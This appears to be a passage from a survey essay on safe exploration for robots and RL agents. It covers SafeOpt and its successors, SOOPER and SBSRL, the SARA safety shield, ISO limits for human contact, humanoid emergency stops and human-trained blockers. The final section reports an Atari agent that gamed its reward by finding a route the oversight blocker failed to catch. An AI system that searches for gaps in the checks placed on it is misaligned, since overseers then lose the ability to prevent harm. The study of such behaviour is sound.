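SafeOpt's theorem holds only for a particular value of β, and calculating that value requires an upper limit on the RKHS norm of the score function. This norm roughly measures how complicated the function is by the standards of the statistical model. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, found that every implementation they knew of had skipped the calculation and used a rule of thumb, often a constant such as 2, 3 or 4, so the theorem did not apply. To test whether this also made SafeOpt unsafe, they ran it 10,000 times on one simulated function.

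| How the researchers set β | Runs with an unsafe trial, out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| Fixed at 2 | 2,862 |
| Calculated from a norm that was too low (2.5) | 1,338 |
| Calculated from the true norm | 0 |

They had set δ to 0.01 for the calculated versions, so a valid guarantee would allow about 100 unsafe runs.

The algorithm therefore works when someone supplies the right norm. But Fiedler and colleagues found no way to derive a bound on that norm from what engineers usually know about a system. Guessing high can make the intervals so wide that the agent never leaves its seed set.

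Their alternative, LoSBO, takes the norm out of the safety check. It accepts a new setting if

measured score − E − L × distance ≥ h,

where E is the largest possible measurement error. The Gaussian process only helps to choose among settings that have passed this check, so a bad model can slow learning down but can't make it unsafe. If L and E are correct, the guarantee has no failure probability at all. LoSBO has no proof that it will find a good setting, though it did well in simulations. It also fails in the same way as SafeOpt in the lifting example if L is really 8.

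*PACSBO* (2024) and *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) instead keep the norm and estimate it from data. The 2025 paper also proves that the resulting algorithm is safe, and it replies to the critique by arguing that Lipschitz constants are about as hard to estimate as norms.

That seems right when data are the only source of information. Fiedler and colleagues had pointed out that estimating L from data requires trials, which already need to be safe. They argue for LoSBO because engineers can sometimes get L another way. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, mention physical knowledge and detailed simulations, and leave practitioners to judge each case. This helps with a motor, whose speed and force have known limits, but it helps less with the man in the armchair, because engineers can't work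 out from the laws of physics how sharply his steadiness changes with the speed of the lift.

### Being able to return

SafeOpt can jump to any setting it has accepted, but a robot in a home has to travel from one situation to the next, and there are some it can't get out of. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) restricts the agent to policies that, with high probability, allow it to recover from any state it visits. A robot following this rule would not roll down a step that it couldn't climb. Sui and colleagues point out that this approach is more general, but that a policy meeting the requirement may not exist, and that the algorithms are far more complex and aren't guaranteed to converge.

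Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, combine the requirement of return with SafeOpt's smoothness rule. Their algorithm, CoLSafe-MDP, adds a state to its safe set only if

1. a nearby safe state has a cautious estimate high enough to cover the distance, as in SafeOpt;
2. the agent can step into the new state from the existing safe set; and
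3. the agent can get back to the existing safe set without passing through any state that fails the smoothness test.

The agent has a probability of at least 1 − δ of never entering a state below the safety threshold. The algorithm estimates safety from a weighted average of nearby measurements, and processing each new measurement takes the same small amount of computation. With a Gaussian process, the computation grows with the cube of the number of measurements.

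Murali and colleagues tested it on terrain data from Mars, treating slopes steeper than 29 degrees as unsafe for a simulated rover. The method had no violations and finished exploring in 0.79 seconds of computation, while an earlier method based on Gaussian processes had one violation and took 10.73 seconds. They also report that it certified 1,979 states as safe, compared with 674 for the earlier method. However, the map was a 40 by 40 grid with only 1,600 cells, fewer than the number of states reported as safe, so that comparison deserves little weight.

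The proof assumes that the agent knows where each action will take it, and that the safety of each place doesn't change. Both assumptions are reasonable for a map of Martian slopes, but the second can fail in a living room, where a toddler may have moved onto a patch of floor that was safe a minute ago.

Safety also depends on what "return" means. A robot that spills tea on the man can still roll back to its charging dock, so a rule that covers only the robot's position would permit the spill. To rule out irreversible harm, designers would have to include the man's condition in the state description and require that it be recoverable too. The robot would then need a model of what injures people, which is much harder to supply than a map.

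### Staying close to a baseline's earnings

Conservative bandits, which Wu and colleagues introduced in 2016, relax the requirement that every trial be safe. The agent has a default strategy and explores alternatives while keeping its total reward close to what the default would have produced. Fiedler and colleagues distinguish this from SafeOpt's setting, in which the agent should always avoid a bad option.

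Suppose the default earns 1 point per errand and the agent's total must stay above 90% of the default's. After 100 errands at the default's standard, the agent can lose about 10 points on experiments. This rule is sensible for a shop trying out new prices but poor for injuries, because every uneventful errand increases the amount of harm the agent is later allowed to cause. If a scald loses the agent 1,000 points, as in the first section's example, the rule would allow one after about 10,000 errands.

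### SOOPER

SafeOpt works for a handful of settings, such as the speed and height of a lift, but a robot that chooses a movement many times a second has far too many possible policies to approve one at a time. Wendl and colleagues at ETH Zurich therefore give the agent a cautious backup policy that is believed to be safe, and the agent switches to it when its own choice looks too risky. Their algorithm, SOOPER, was published in January 2026 and works on the constrained problems of the previous section, with a budget d.

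SOOPER learns a model of how the world responds to actions. For each situation and action, the model gives a prediction and an uncertainty σ. Before taking an action, the agent estimates what would happen if it took that action and then let the backup policy finish the episode:

pessimistic cost = expected total of (c + λσ),

where c is the safety cost of each step and λ sets how heavily to penalise uncertainty. If λ is large enough, this figure is at least as high as the cost under any model that is still consistent with the data. The agent takes its own action only if

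cost so far + pessimistic cost < d.

Otherwise the backup policy acts.

Suppose the home robot has a budget of 25 overly fast movements near people per day, with no discounting. By noon it has made 10. It considers a new way of clearing the table, for which the model predicts 8 more, and the uncertainty penalty is 5. The total is 23, so the robot goes ahead. Later, when it has made 14, it considers a new way to help the man up, with 6 more predicted and an uncertainty penalty of 7. The total is 27, so the backup policy takes over. If further data reduced the penalty from 7 to 3, the total would be 23 and the robot could try the same action.

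The rule works because the agent takes an action of its own only if the backup policy could still finish the episode within the budget. It can visit situations that the backup policy would avoid, as long as it leaves enough of the budget to get out of them.

#### Planning inside the model

SOOPER works out what the agent should try in the real world by practising inside its learned model, where mistakes hurt nobody. It uses an ordinary reinforcement learning method, but ends each imagined episode when the backup policy would have taken over. The agent then receives a low estimate of the reward the backup policy would have gone on to earn, so it can do better only by finding a way to earn more without triggering the backup.

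The agent also receives a bonus for visiting parts of the model where uncertainty is high. Part of this bonus encourages it to look for reward, as in other optimistic methods. The rest encourages it to gather data that would show more policies to be safe, even where it expects little reward. Without the second part, the agent might not gather enough data to show that the best policy is safe.

When Wendl and colleagues removed the early endings in two simulated tasks, the agent continued to incur high costs because nothing in its training taught it to avoid situations that trigger the backup. With the early endings, it relied on the backup less and less as training went on.

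#### The two theorems

The safety theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected cost is within the budget in every episode, including the first.

The regret theorem compares the agent's reward with that of the best policy that respects the budget. Over N episodes, the total shortfall is at most on the order of

Γ^(7/2) × √N,

where Γ, the maximum information gain, measures how much there is to learn about the world from the data collected. The average shortfall per episode goes to zero if Γ grows more slowly than about the seventh root of N. That is a demanding condition, but it holds when the world's behaviour is very smooth. The theorem limits the reward lost over the whole of learning, whereas earlier guarantees of this type covered only the final policy.

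#### Experiments

In the main simulations, Wendl and colleagues trained a backup policy in one version of a task and then had SOOPER learn in another version with different physics. The five tasks included walking, swinging up a pole on a moving cart and driving a race car around obstacles. They compared SOOPER with SAILR, an earlier method that also uses a backup policy, and with two standard methods for constrained problems, CRPO and primal-dual learning. All four methods started from the same policy.

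SOOPER stayed within the limit throughout training on all five tasks. On each task, it matched or beat the final reward of every other method that stayed within the limit. Each cost figure was an average over 128 episodes, so individual episodes may have exceeded the limit.

The quality of the backup policy affected learning as well as safety. In one test, the agent had to reach a target half the usual size. A hand-written backup that only braked kept the agent within the limit, but the agent learned more slowly than with a backup trained on the larger target. When the agent had to learn its own policy from scratch, it failed to master the task within 200 episodes with either backup.

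The researchers also trained SOOPER on a real remote-controlled race car that received commands 60 times a second and had to reach a goal behind three tyres. The backup policy came from a simple physics simulator. They ran the experiment with five random seeds. By the end, the car earned roughly twice the backup policy's reward, and its measured cost stayed within the limit throughout. In a second version, they trained the backup policy on about ten minutes of recorded driving and got similar results.

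This is good evidence that a fast physical machine can improve by trial while staying within a budget. It is weaker evidence about safety around people, because no people were part of the task and the obstacles stayed where they were. The cost of hitting a tyre was the car's kinetic energy, so a gentle knock added little to the total. Such a knock is harmless to a tyre but could seriously injure a frail man standing up from his chair.

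### ActSafe and the 2026 alternatives

ActSafe, which As and colleagues published in 2025, is SOOPER's closest predecessor. It also learns a model and requires safety under the worst version of the world that fits the data. But it first explores without regard to reward, and only then uses what it has learned to do the task. Its theorem therefore covers reward only for the final policy, and performance can be very poor until then. A home robot would spend a period moving cautiously, without doing useful work, before it cleared any tables.

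*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (SBSRL) checks a policy against a sample of possible models of the world instead of searching for the worst case. The agent accepts a policy only if its expected cost is under the budget, by a margin, in every sampled model. Each policy must also be expected to gather a minimum amount of information, which SBSRL requires instead of adding a bonus for exploring. When no safe policy can meet that minimum, the agent has little left to learn and stops exploring.

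| Method | Condition for safety | How it explores | What the theorem says about reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| ActSafe | Cost within budget in the worst plausible model | Gathers information first, then pursues reward | Near-optimal final policy |
| SOOPER | Backup policy could still finish within budget | Pursues reward plus a bonus for uncertainty | Limited total shortfall over all episodes |
| SBSRL | Cost within budget in every sampled model | Pursues reward, subject to a minimum of information | Near-optimal final policy among those it can reach safely |
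| CoLSafe-MDP | Every state above the threshold, with a way back | Maps the safe states first, then pursues reward | Near-optimal final policy within the safe set |

On a simulated pendulum, SBSRL found a good policy in fewer episodes than two versions of ActSafe that only explored for their first three or five episodes. It stayed within the limit throughout, while a version that checked only the average model exceeded it. In further simulations, it stayed within the limit and earned more reward than the safe methods it was compared with, including SOOPER. On the real race car, with three seeds and 75 episodes, it improved on its starting policy and again stayed within its limit, which the researchers had set high enough to allow light contact with the tyres.

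The research teams overlap heavily. Yarden As and Andreas Krause both co-wrote ActSafe, SOOPER and SBSRL, and Krause also co-wrote the original SafeOpt paper. The comparisons are therefore not independent tests, but they help show how the ideas developed.

### Do the assumptions hold?

Sui and colleagues called safe learning without any assumptions "clearly a hopeless task". The need for prior knowledge is therefore an objection to these methods only if nobody could have that knowledge about a robot in a home.

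#### Smoothness

SOOPER's theorems require known Lipschitz constants for the reward, the safety cost and the way the world responds to actions. They also require a known bound on an RKHS norm, as SBSRL's theorems do, so Fiedler and colleagues' criticism of SafeOpt applies to the theory behind both methods.

Physical contact is a further problem. A robot hand one millimetre from the man's arm does no harm, but one millimetre further on it may bruise him. If the cost jumps at the moment of contact, no Lipschitz constant is large enough. The race car's cost jumps from zero to the car's kinetic energy at the edge of a tyre, so the theorem doesn't cover the experiment. Its good result is evidence that the algorithm can work without the smoothness assumption, but doesn't confirm the guarantee.

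#### Calibrated uncertainty

The agent's uncertainty also has to be calibrated, meaning that the truth lies within the model's plausible range. If the model is overconfident, the pessimistic cost estimate is too low and the backup policy takes over too late.

The theory protects against this with very large safety margins. In SOOPER's theorem, for instance, the penalty on uncertainty is

λ = C × γ/(1 − γ) × (1 + √n) × β/s,

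where n is the number of variables that describe the situation, s is the level of random noise, and C is at least the largest possible cost of a single step. With the illustrative values C = 1, γ = 0.99, n = 4, β = 2 and s = 0.1, λ is 5,940. An uncertainty of just 0.01 at a single step would then add about 59 to the estimated cost, more than twice a budget of 25, and the agent would hardly ever get to act for itself. In their experiments, Wendl and colleagues treated λ as an adjustable setting. Higher values made the agent more reliably safe, and lower values let it earn more.

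SBSRL has a similar gap between theory and practice. Its theorem requires enough sampled models for at least one to be close to the truth. For four variables, a norm limit of 3 and a 5% chance of failure, the formula gives a minimum of roughly 200 million models. In their experiments, the researchers used 30 with Gaussian processes and five with neural networks.

Both race-car experiments used several neural networks and measured uncertainty by how much their predictions disagreed. The SBSRL paper states that its theorems do not cover this version. Disagreement is a reasonable warning sign, but networks trained on the same data can all make the same mistake. If none of the training data included a walking stick hooked over the arm of the chair, the networks might all predict an easy lift, and the measured uncertainty would be low.

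#### A safe policy to start from

SOOPER's backup policy must have an expected cost no higher than that of the best permitted policy from every situation, including any the agent reaches by experimenting. This is a stricter requirement than behaving safely when run on its own from the start of an episode.

Stopping, the obvious backup for a home robot, is safe only in some situations. The robot can stop while crossing an empty room, but if it has lifted a man halfway out of his chair, it has to lower him or finish the lift. Wendl and colleagues make a related criticism of an earlier method, MASE, which assumes an emergency stop that can in effect halt time in any state.

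Designers can train a backup policy in a simulator or on recorded data, but each source needs its own safety argument. A simulator helps only if designers can bound how far it departs from reality. For the race car, SBSRL used 25,000 real steps of data collected with a policy that was already safe. In simulation, it also started from data gathered by policies that might have been unsafe. Doing the same in a home would only move the dangerous trials to an earlier stage.

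#### The chance of failure

All of these guarantees except LoSBO's can fail with some small probability δ. If a company sets δ at 1% and sells robots to 1,000 homes, where each robot learns separately, the guarantee could fail in about ten homes, and it doesn't limit how bad those failures are. Even when their guarantees hold, SOOPER and SBSRL limit only average harm.

#### Resets between episodes

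SOOPER and SBSRL also assume a reset after every episode, and both papers list learning without resets as an open problem. A researcher can put the race car back on its starting line after a bad run, but a robot in a home starts each day in the conditions left by the day before. If the man hurts his hip on Monday, a lifting speed that was safe for him before the injury may not be safe on Tuesday.

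## Safety shields for robots working beside people

Most of the guarantees in the previous section limit average harm and rely on what the agent has learned about its surroundings. A shield is a separate mechanism that checks each action the agent proposes and replaces any it cannot verify as safe. Even an agent that has learned nothing can therefore practise safely on the real machine, provided the shield's model of the world is right.

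*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) brought the idea into reinforcement learning from formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves systems correct. Designers supply a rule that the agent must never break and a rough model of everything the surroundings might do. Before learning starts, a computer treats the problem as a game against the surroundings and finds every situation from which the agent can keep the rule indefinitely, even if the surroundings always respond in the worst way the model allows. During learning, the shield permits only actions that are certain to lead to another of these situations.

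One example is a water tank that must stay below 100 litres and never run dry. Opening the valve lets in up to 2 litres a second, and once the valve has moved, it must stay in position for three seconds. The shield forbids the agent to open the valve above 93 litres, because from 94 litres, three seconds of inflow could fill the tank. A check that looked only one second ahead would let the agent open the valve at 97 litres, and the tank could then overflow before the valve could be closed.

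A shield placed before the agent gives it a list of safe actions to choose from, while one placed after the agent overrides only its unsafe choices. The second kind works even on an agent that has finished learning. In a driving simulation, the agent without a shield was still hitting walls at the end of training, while the shielded agents never hit one.

The tank's shield mainly has to track the water level and the valve. A person beside a robot arm can move a head, elbow or hand in any direction, which creates too many possibilities to check in advance. Shields for robot arms therefore run their checks while the robot moves. They take many of their limits from industrial safety standards.

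### Keeping clear of people, or touching them gently

ISO 10218 is the international safety standard for industrial robots. Its first part covers the robot and its second the workplace around it. ISO (2025) published the current edition of the second part in February 2025. According to IBF Solutions, a machinery-safety company, that edition now includes the rules for robots that work alongside people, which used to be in a separate document, ISO/TS 15066. A worker may guide the robot by hand, and there are two ways to protect people while it moves by itself.

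Speed and separation monitoring means that the robot stops before anyone can reach it. The distance it must keep depends on how far a person can travel while it is stopping:

distance = walking speed × stopping time.

Another standard, ISO 13855, sets a person's walking speed at 1.6 metres per second. If an arm's joints turn at 2 radians per second and brake at 10 radians per second squared, the arm needs about 2/10 = 0.2 seconds to stop, and the person covers 1.6 × 0.2 = 0.32 metres in that time. A real installation also has to allow for the delay before braking starts.

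Power and force limiting lets a moving robot touch a person, as long as the force, pressure or energy of the contact stays below a limit for that part of the body. The energy of a moving robot link is

E = ½mv²,

where v is its speed and m its effective mass, meaning how heavy the arm feels at the point of contact. An arm with an effective mass of 4.26 kg carries ½ × 4.26 × 1² = 2.13 joules at 1 metre per second. At half that speed it carries a quarter of the energy, 0.53 joules.

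Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues (2024), in *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments*, compiled energy limits from the standard and from injury experiments. The table gives some of these limits in joules. Clamping means the robot traps part of the body against something solid, such as a tabletop, or between two of its own links. In free contact, the body part can move away.

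| Part of the body | Blunt tool, clamping or free | Edged tool, clamping | Edged tool, free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.375 |
| Upper arm | 1.5 | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| Chest | 1.6 | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| Face | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.11 |

Under these limits, the 4.26 kg arm could move an edged tool toward a hand at about 0.42 metres per second if the hand was free to move, but only at about 0.10 metres per second if the tool could clamp the hand.

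The limits are rough. They allow a wedge-shaped tool to hit a free hand with 2 joules, four times the limit for a blunt tool, apparently because the limits for blunt tools are based on pain and those for sharp tools on skin damage. The limits for sharp tools are also based on the assumption that human skin behaves like dew claws, the small claws higher up an animal's leg.

The standard also has a simpler option. In its 2024 final draft, which Thumm and colleagues used, any contact with a blunt robot counts as safe if the robot is moving at less than 0.25 metres per second. They object that this rule does not protect people from heavy or sharp robots, and the arithmetic supports them. At 0.25 metres per second, the 4.26 kg arm carries 0.13 joules. This is well under the limit for a blunt blow to the hand, slightly over the limit for the face, and more than six times the limit for an edge that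 clamps a hand. With an effective mass of 20 kg, it would carry 0.63 joules, which is over the limit even for a blunt blow to the hand. The objection about mass is the stronger one, because the rule already excludes sharp robots but sets no limit on mass, which affects the energy of a blow along with speed.

### One control cycle of SARA shield

SARA shield, which Thumm and colleagues developed at the Technical University of Munich, lets a robot arm run at full speed when nobody can reach it and slows it only as much as a possible contact requires. On their robot, the controller ran its six-step cycle about 167 times a second.

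1. **Plan.** The shield turns the agent's action into an intended movement. It takes the next 6 milliseconds of that movement and adds a complete braking movement along the same path.
2. **Predict.** It computes everywhere that each robot link and each part of the person's body could be until the robot has stopped. This is called reachability analysis. The calculation starts from the person's measured position, adds the largest expected measurement error, and assumes that any part of the body could move in any direction at up to 1.6 metres per second.
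3. **Look for contact.** If the robot's space and the person's space do not overlap at any moment, the plan passes.
4. **Classify the contact.** If they do overlap, the shield assumes clamping unless it can rule it out. It can do so if the person cannot reach a solid surface, if the gap between the robot and the surface is wider than the part of the body at risk, or if the link is moving away from the surface.
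5. **Check the energy.** The shield compares the arm's kinetic energy with the limit for that part of the body, tool shape and type of contact.
6. **Execute or brake.** If the plan passes at every moment, the robot carries out the next 6 milliseconds of the intended movement. If not, it follows the last braking movement that passed.

Suppose the arm is lowering an edged tool toward a table where someone is working. High above the table, the tool could bump the person's hand but not trap it, so the energy limit is 0.375 joules. Closer to the table, the tool could pin the hand against the surface, so the limit drops to 0.02 joules. The arm must slow down before it gets that close. Every plan includes the braking movement, so the shield checks in advance whether the arm can slow down in time.

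### Why safety holds by induction

The proof that the robot stays safe uses induction. It shows that the robot is safe at the start and that each cycle keeps it safe.

The arm starts at rest, which counts as safe. Suppose the arm has a braking plan that passed the checks. If the next plan also passes, the arm moves for 6 milliseconds and then has a new braking plan that has passed. If the next plan fails, the arm follows the old braking plan and comes to rest. In both cases, it still has a safe way to stop, so the same argument applies to every later cycle.

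The shield therefore only has to calculate where a person could get to while the arm is stopping, not what they will do over the next minute. Braking is the backup policy here. Unlike SOOPER, which learns its model of the world, SARA shield uses fixed limits on how people and the robot can move.

### How much work the robot can still do

A robot must be able to do its work as well as be safe, so Thumm and colleagues measured how much work an arm could do under different safety methods. They recorded six people doing five tasks, such as stacking blocks and driving screws, next to a stationary arm, then simulated how the arm would have moved under each method. The table shows how much of its path the arm completed with a blunt tool, compared with an arm that had no safety system. The last column gives the researchers' own assessment of whether each method is provably safe.

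| Method | How the robot protects people | Path completed | Provably safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed stop zone | Stops if anyone is within 1.17 m of its base | 6.8% | Yes |
| Constant low speed | Never exceeds 0.25 m/s | 38.5% | No |
| Last-moment stop | Stops just before anyone could reach it | 59.2% | Yes |
| Low-speed zone | Slows to 0.25 m/s if anyone is within 0.73 m | 64.5% | No |
| Mass-based limit | Sets its speed by effective mass | 83.4% | No |
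| SARA shield, one contact type | Treats every contact as clamping | 82.3% | Yes |
| SARA shield | Separates clamping from free contact | 92.6% | Yes |

When the researchers repeated the comparison on a real arm with a person working next to it, the results were close to the simulated figures, even though people might behave differently beside a moving arm. SARA shield completed 93.7% of the path, and the last-moment stop completed 55.9%.

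The gain from separating clamping from free contact is harder to interpret. Separating them raised the result for blunt tools by about ten percentage points, but the published limits for blunt tools are the same for both contact types, so the distinction should have made no difference under those limits.

The researchers also tested the arm in deliberate collisions. In 100 clamping collisions with a force sensor, covering four tool shapes and five parts of the body, no measured force exceeded its limit. In a second test, the arm struck a pendulum that could swing away, and the pendulum never picked up more energy than the shield allowed. These results are good evidence that the arm slows down enough when the shield has a person's correct position. For the force tests, though, the researchers entered the position of the body part by hand, so those tests did not measure how well the system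 tracks people.

### What a shield does to learning

A shield changes the experience an agent learns from. *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm and Althoff, 2022) studied this in simulation with an earlier shield, which stops the arm at the last moment so that it never touches anyone while it is moving. A six-jointed arm had to reach a target while a person, replayed from a motion-capture recording, walked up to the table and used a wrench. The agent chose a new movement five times a second, and the shield checked it 250 times a second. Training lasted 6,000 episodes.

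With random targets, the unshielded agent had a dangerous collision in about 20% of episodes, or roughly 1,200 episodes, while the shielded agent had none. Both eventually reached the target about 65% of the time, although the unshielded agent learned slightly faster. Another 10% of the shielded agent's episodes ended when the recorded person walked into the stationary arm, which the researchers counted as a safe collision. In the remaining 25%, it ran out of time, mostly because the person blocked the way.

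In a second experiment, the person always stood on the shortest path to the target. The unshielded agent hit the person in almost every episode in the first half of training and in about a quarter of episodes in the second half. Each collision ended the episode, so the agent seldom got far enough to discover that a longer route worked, and it never learned to reach the target. The shielded agent learned to go around the person.

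The result depends on how often an unshielded agent would collide. It also comes from a single recording of a person who never flinched or stepped aside. The researchers shifted this recording by up to 20 centimetres and one second between episodes.

An agent that trains behind a shield may never become safe without it. When the shield replaces an action, designers have to decide what reward the agent should record for the action it originally chose. If they credit that action with the reward the safe one earned, the agent has no reason to stop proposing dangerous actions. They can punish it instead, but Alshiekh and colleagues point out that this does not guarantee dangerous actions will disappear from the final policy. Either way, the shield has to stay on after training. Even a year without accidents would not justify removing it, because that record would be evidence only that the agent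 and shield are safe together.

Punishing an agent for blocked actions can also make it worse at its task. Alshiekh and colleagues had a simulated robot visit places on a grid while avoiding a moving opponent. The punished agents settled on longer routes than necessary. The only agent that found the shortest route received no punishment and proposed three actions at a time, in order of preference, so that the shield could pick the first safe one.

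Frequent interventions are a problem too, because sudden braking is uncomfortable for people and hard on the robot. Thumm, Pelat and Althoff (2023), in *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, first tried penalizing interventions in Safety Gym, the simulated environments described earlier. A penalty of 0.01 per intervention made no difference. With a penalty of 0.1, the agent avoided the shield above all else and earned much less reward.

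They then checked each proposed action in full before the robot started it. If the action was likely to trigger the brakes, one method tried random alternatives until one passed, and another moved the target to a nearby point that the robot could reach safely. In a simulation of an arm working near a person, the shield intervened in 2.5% of steps without these methods, and in up to 7.5% early in training. Both methods reduced the intervention rate to about 0.25%. Random replacement did not reduce the agent's performance, while moving the target reduced it a little. In Safety Gym, random replacement worked less well because it often failed to find a safe alternative.

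These methods put a second filter in front of the shield, so the shield can intervene less often even if the agent itself has not learned to be careful. The researchers also tried to teach the agent to avoid interventions with the PID Lagrangian method. In the simulation with a person, the method failed to find a policy that both did the task well and needed fewer interventions, even after extensive tuning.

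### What shields miss

A shield's proof covers only the world its designers modeled, so the guarantee lapses when the model is wrong. In the game that Alshiekh and colleagues use to produce their shield, the agent wins automatically if the surroundings do something that is impossible under the model. This is still a reasonable way to build a shield.

#### Sensor errors

SARA shield relies on a known limit on measurement error. Suppose the limit is 2 centimetres, and a loose sleeve makes a hand appear 10 centimetres from its true position. The hand may then be outside the space the shield checks, so the shield could allow a movement that hits it. The shield also can't protect someone the sensors don't detect, such as a toddler behind an armchair.

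Thumm and colleagues used a laboratory motion-tracking system, which few homes will have. They say that laser scanners or depth cameras would also work, but larger measurement errors would force the robot to keep further away. Allowing for obstacles hidden behind others would also have made the shield more restrictive, so in their 2023 Safety Gym experiments they gave it the exact position of every obstacle.

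#### Assumptions about people

The human speed limit that SARA shield assumes is also open to question. It uses 1.6 metres per second for every part of the body, which is the ISO 13855 figure for a walking person. The standard's figure for a reaching hand is 2 metres per second, which Thumm and Althoff used in 2022. During a stop of 0.2 seconds, a hand moving at that speed would travel 8 centimetres further than SARA shield allows for.

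SARA shield also assumes that people do not move into the robot in a way that hurts them. Its energy check counts only the robot's motion. A hand with an effective mass of 0.6 kg moving at 1.6 metres per second carries 0.77 joules, more than the blunt limit of 0.49 joules. The mass-based method in the table failed the researchers' safety assessment because it assumes that people stand still. SARA shield accounts for people's movement when predicting whether contact is possible, but not when calculating how hard the contact would be.

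#### Hazards outside the specification

A shield that checks only for collisions does not prevent spills. If a child runs up to a home robot carrying a mug of hot tea, the shield may stop the arm in time but throw the tea over the child. In the 2022 simulations, emergency braking could be five times as hard as ordinary acceleration. A shield could limit braking when the mug is full, but the robot would then take longer to stop and would have to keep further away from people. Designers would also need a model of when tea spills.

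Dropped objects raise the same problem. An arm can stop completely and still let go of a pan, or, as in the earlier lamp example, pull a pitcher it never touches off a table. SARA shield calculates where the robot and the person could be, but not where objects could fall.

The induction argument holds only if stopping is safe, and for some hazards it is not. The 2023 Safety Gym tasks included buttons that the robot was not supposed to press, and a button could change from right to wrong the moment the robot touched it. A robot that stopped there would still be breaking the rule, so the researchers left buttons out of the shield. Their shielded robots hit no obstacles but continued to press wrong buttons. Stopping is also unsafe during the half-finished lift described in the previous section.

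### Robots that fall when they stop

The usual emergency stop cuts a robot's power. A robot arm bolted to a table then stays put, but a walking humanoid falls over and could land on the person the stop was meant to protect. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) call this the fail-passive gap in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*.

The problem is becoming more pressing. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026), in *What “Safe Robot” Means*, cite about 2,500 humanoids shipped in 2024 and a projection of around 82,000 for 2026, although most robots in use are still single-purpose industrial machines. They also point out that a robot making 10,000 movements a day would make 100 mistakes a day even if it got 99% of them right.

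Ding and colleagues at Siemens set up a Unitree G1 humanoid robot in a 3 by 1.5 metre work area. When someone crossed a light beam at the open side, a safety controller commanded the robot to stop and stand still. They put the worst-case time from detection to standstill at about 1.1 seconds. In that time a person walking at 1.6 metres per second would cover 1.76 metres, more than the width of the work area, and the robot could also be walking toward them.

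A sudden halt can make the robot fall, so stopping faster is not always safer. If the robot has one foot in the air, it usually has to finish the step before stopping. In 12 trials, the researchers cut the robot's communications while it was moving. It stopped without falling every time, but took up to 1.3 seconds.

The light beam and controller are standard industrial parts with known failure rates. In a comparable Siemens system for ordinary machines, the switches that cut the power are estimated to fail dangerously 1.45 times per billion hours, or about once in 79,000 years of operation. Nobody has a comparable figure for the software that keeps the humanoid upright, so Ding and colleagues do not claim that the whole robot meets an industrial safety grade.

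A shield for a humanoid would need to identify the positions from which the robot can stop safely. Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, trained a neural network to predict this. They recorded the G1 as it picked up objects, carried them and put them down, then simulated an emergency stop from many moments in the recordings. On five new recordings from the real robot, the network recognised 94.1% of the moments when a stop would fail, but raised false alarms in 30.0% of those when it would succeed. In most of the task's failures, the robot's arms hit something while its legs stood still, so the results are weaker evidence about falls.

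The network was also less reliable on unfamiliar floors. In simulation, it recognised 88.8% of dangerous moments under normal conditions but only 74.7% when the floor had more grip, because the robot could trip in ways that were missing from the training data.

With a more cautious setting, Sun and colleagues reached a detection rate above 99% in simulation, but also raised a false alarm in 38% of safe cases. They argue that this detection rate satisfies the risk-reduction requirements of SIL 2, an industrial safety grade. Ding and colleagues, three of whom co-wrote the paper on the network, say that such a monitor can reduce the risk but does not by itself provide a case for certification. They seem right, since the standards they use grade a safety system by its dangerous failures per hour, which can't be read from a percentage of simulated cases.

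The written standards also have gaps. BSI, the British standards body, notes that ISO 10218 does not cover the risks of robots that move around. ISO has a committee draft of a standard for industrial robots that balance themselves, including legged ones. According to DIN, the German standards body, the planned European version will not cover dangerous loads such as molten metals and acids.

None of this would settle the rules for a robot in a home. The current edition of ISO 10218-2 excludes household products and robots that lift people, so it would not apply to the robot that helps a man out of his armchair. ISO is preparing safety requirements common to industrial and service robots, including service robots for people of any age or ability, but these are still in working draft.

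## Human supervisors who intervene or answer questions

A shield guards only against dangers its designers described in advance, but a person watching the robot can also notice others, such as a mug sliding toward the edge of a tray. In most experiments on real machines, a person watches and takes over when something looks wrong. Most theoretical work on irreversible harm instead deals with agents that ask for help in unfamiliar situations. Either arrangement protects people only if the supervisor is competent, available and quick enough.

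### Teaching a program to block catastrophes

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, had a person watch agents learn three Atari video games and block every catastrophic action. Atari games involve no real catastrophes, so the researchers chose which events to count as catastrophic: moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting the agent's own barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level of Road Runner.

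1. For about four and a half hours, a person watched the game at reduced speed. When the agent proposed a catastrophic action, the person substituted a safe one and the agent received a penalty.
2. The researchers trained a neural network, called the blocker, to imitate the person's decisions.
3. The blocker replaced the person, and the game ran at normal speed for another 12 to 24 hours.

Agents with no oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. In Pong and Space Invaders, the blocker prevented all catastrophes, and the agents still learned to play well. The Pong blocker even stopped an agent that the researchers had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone.

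In a comparison without blocking, the agent received a large penalty for each catastrophe but never stopped causing them. In Pong, this was because it forgot what it had learned. As training continued, the probability it gave to a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and 30%, so it had to repeat the mistake occasionally to relearn how bad it was. The blocker therefore had to stay on permanently.

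Road Runner went less well. The blocker cut the death rate from 0.005 per frame to 0.0001, still one death every 10,000 frames. An earlier version had failed almost completely. The agent could score more points by dying at the right moment and repeating the easy first level than by playing the second. The early blocker stopped the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent found another. It ran along the top of the screen and waited in the corner for the Coyote to kill it, and the blocker did not classify this as dangerous. The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the human overseers' 20,000 labelled frames, and retraining on the corrected labels cut the death rate twentyfold. An agent that gains from a harmful act will in effect search for gaps in whatever blocks it, and some of those gaps come from labelling mistakes by tired or careless people.

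Saunders and colleagues also worked out how much human time the method needs:

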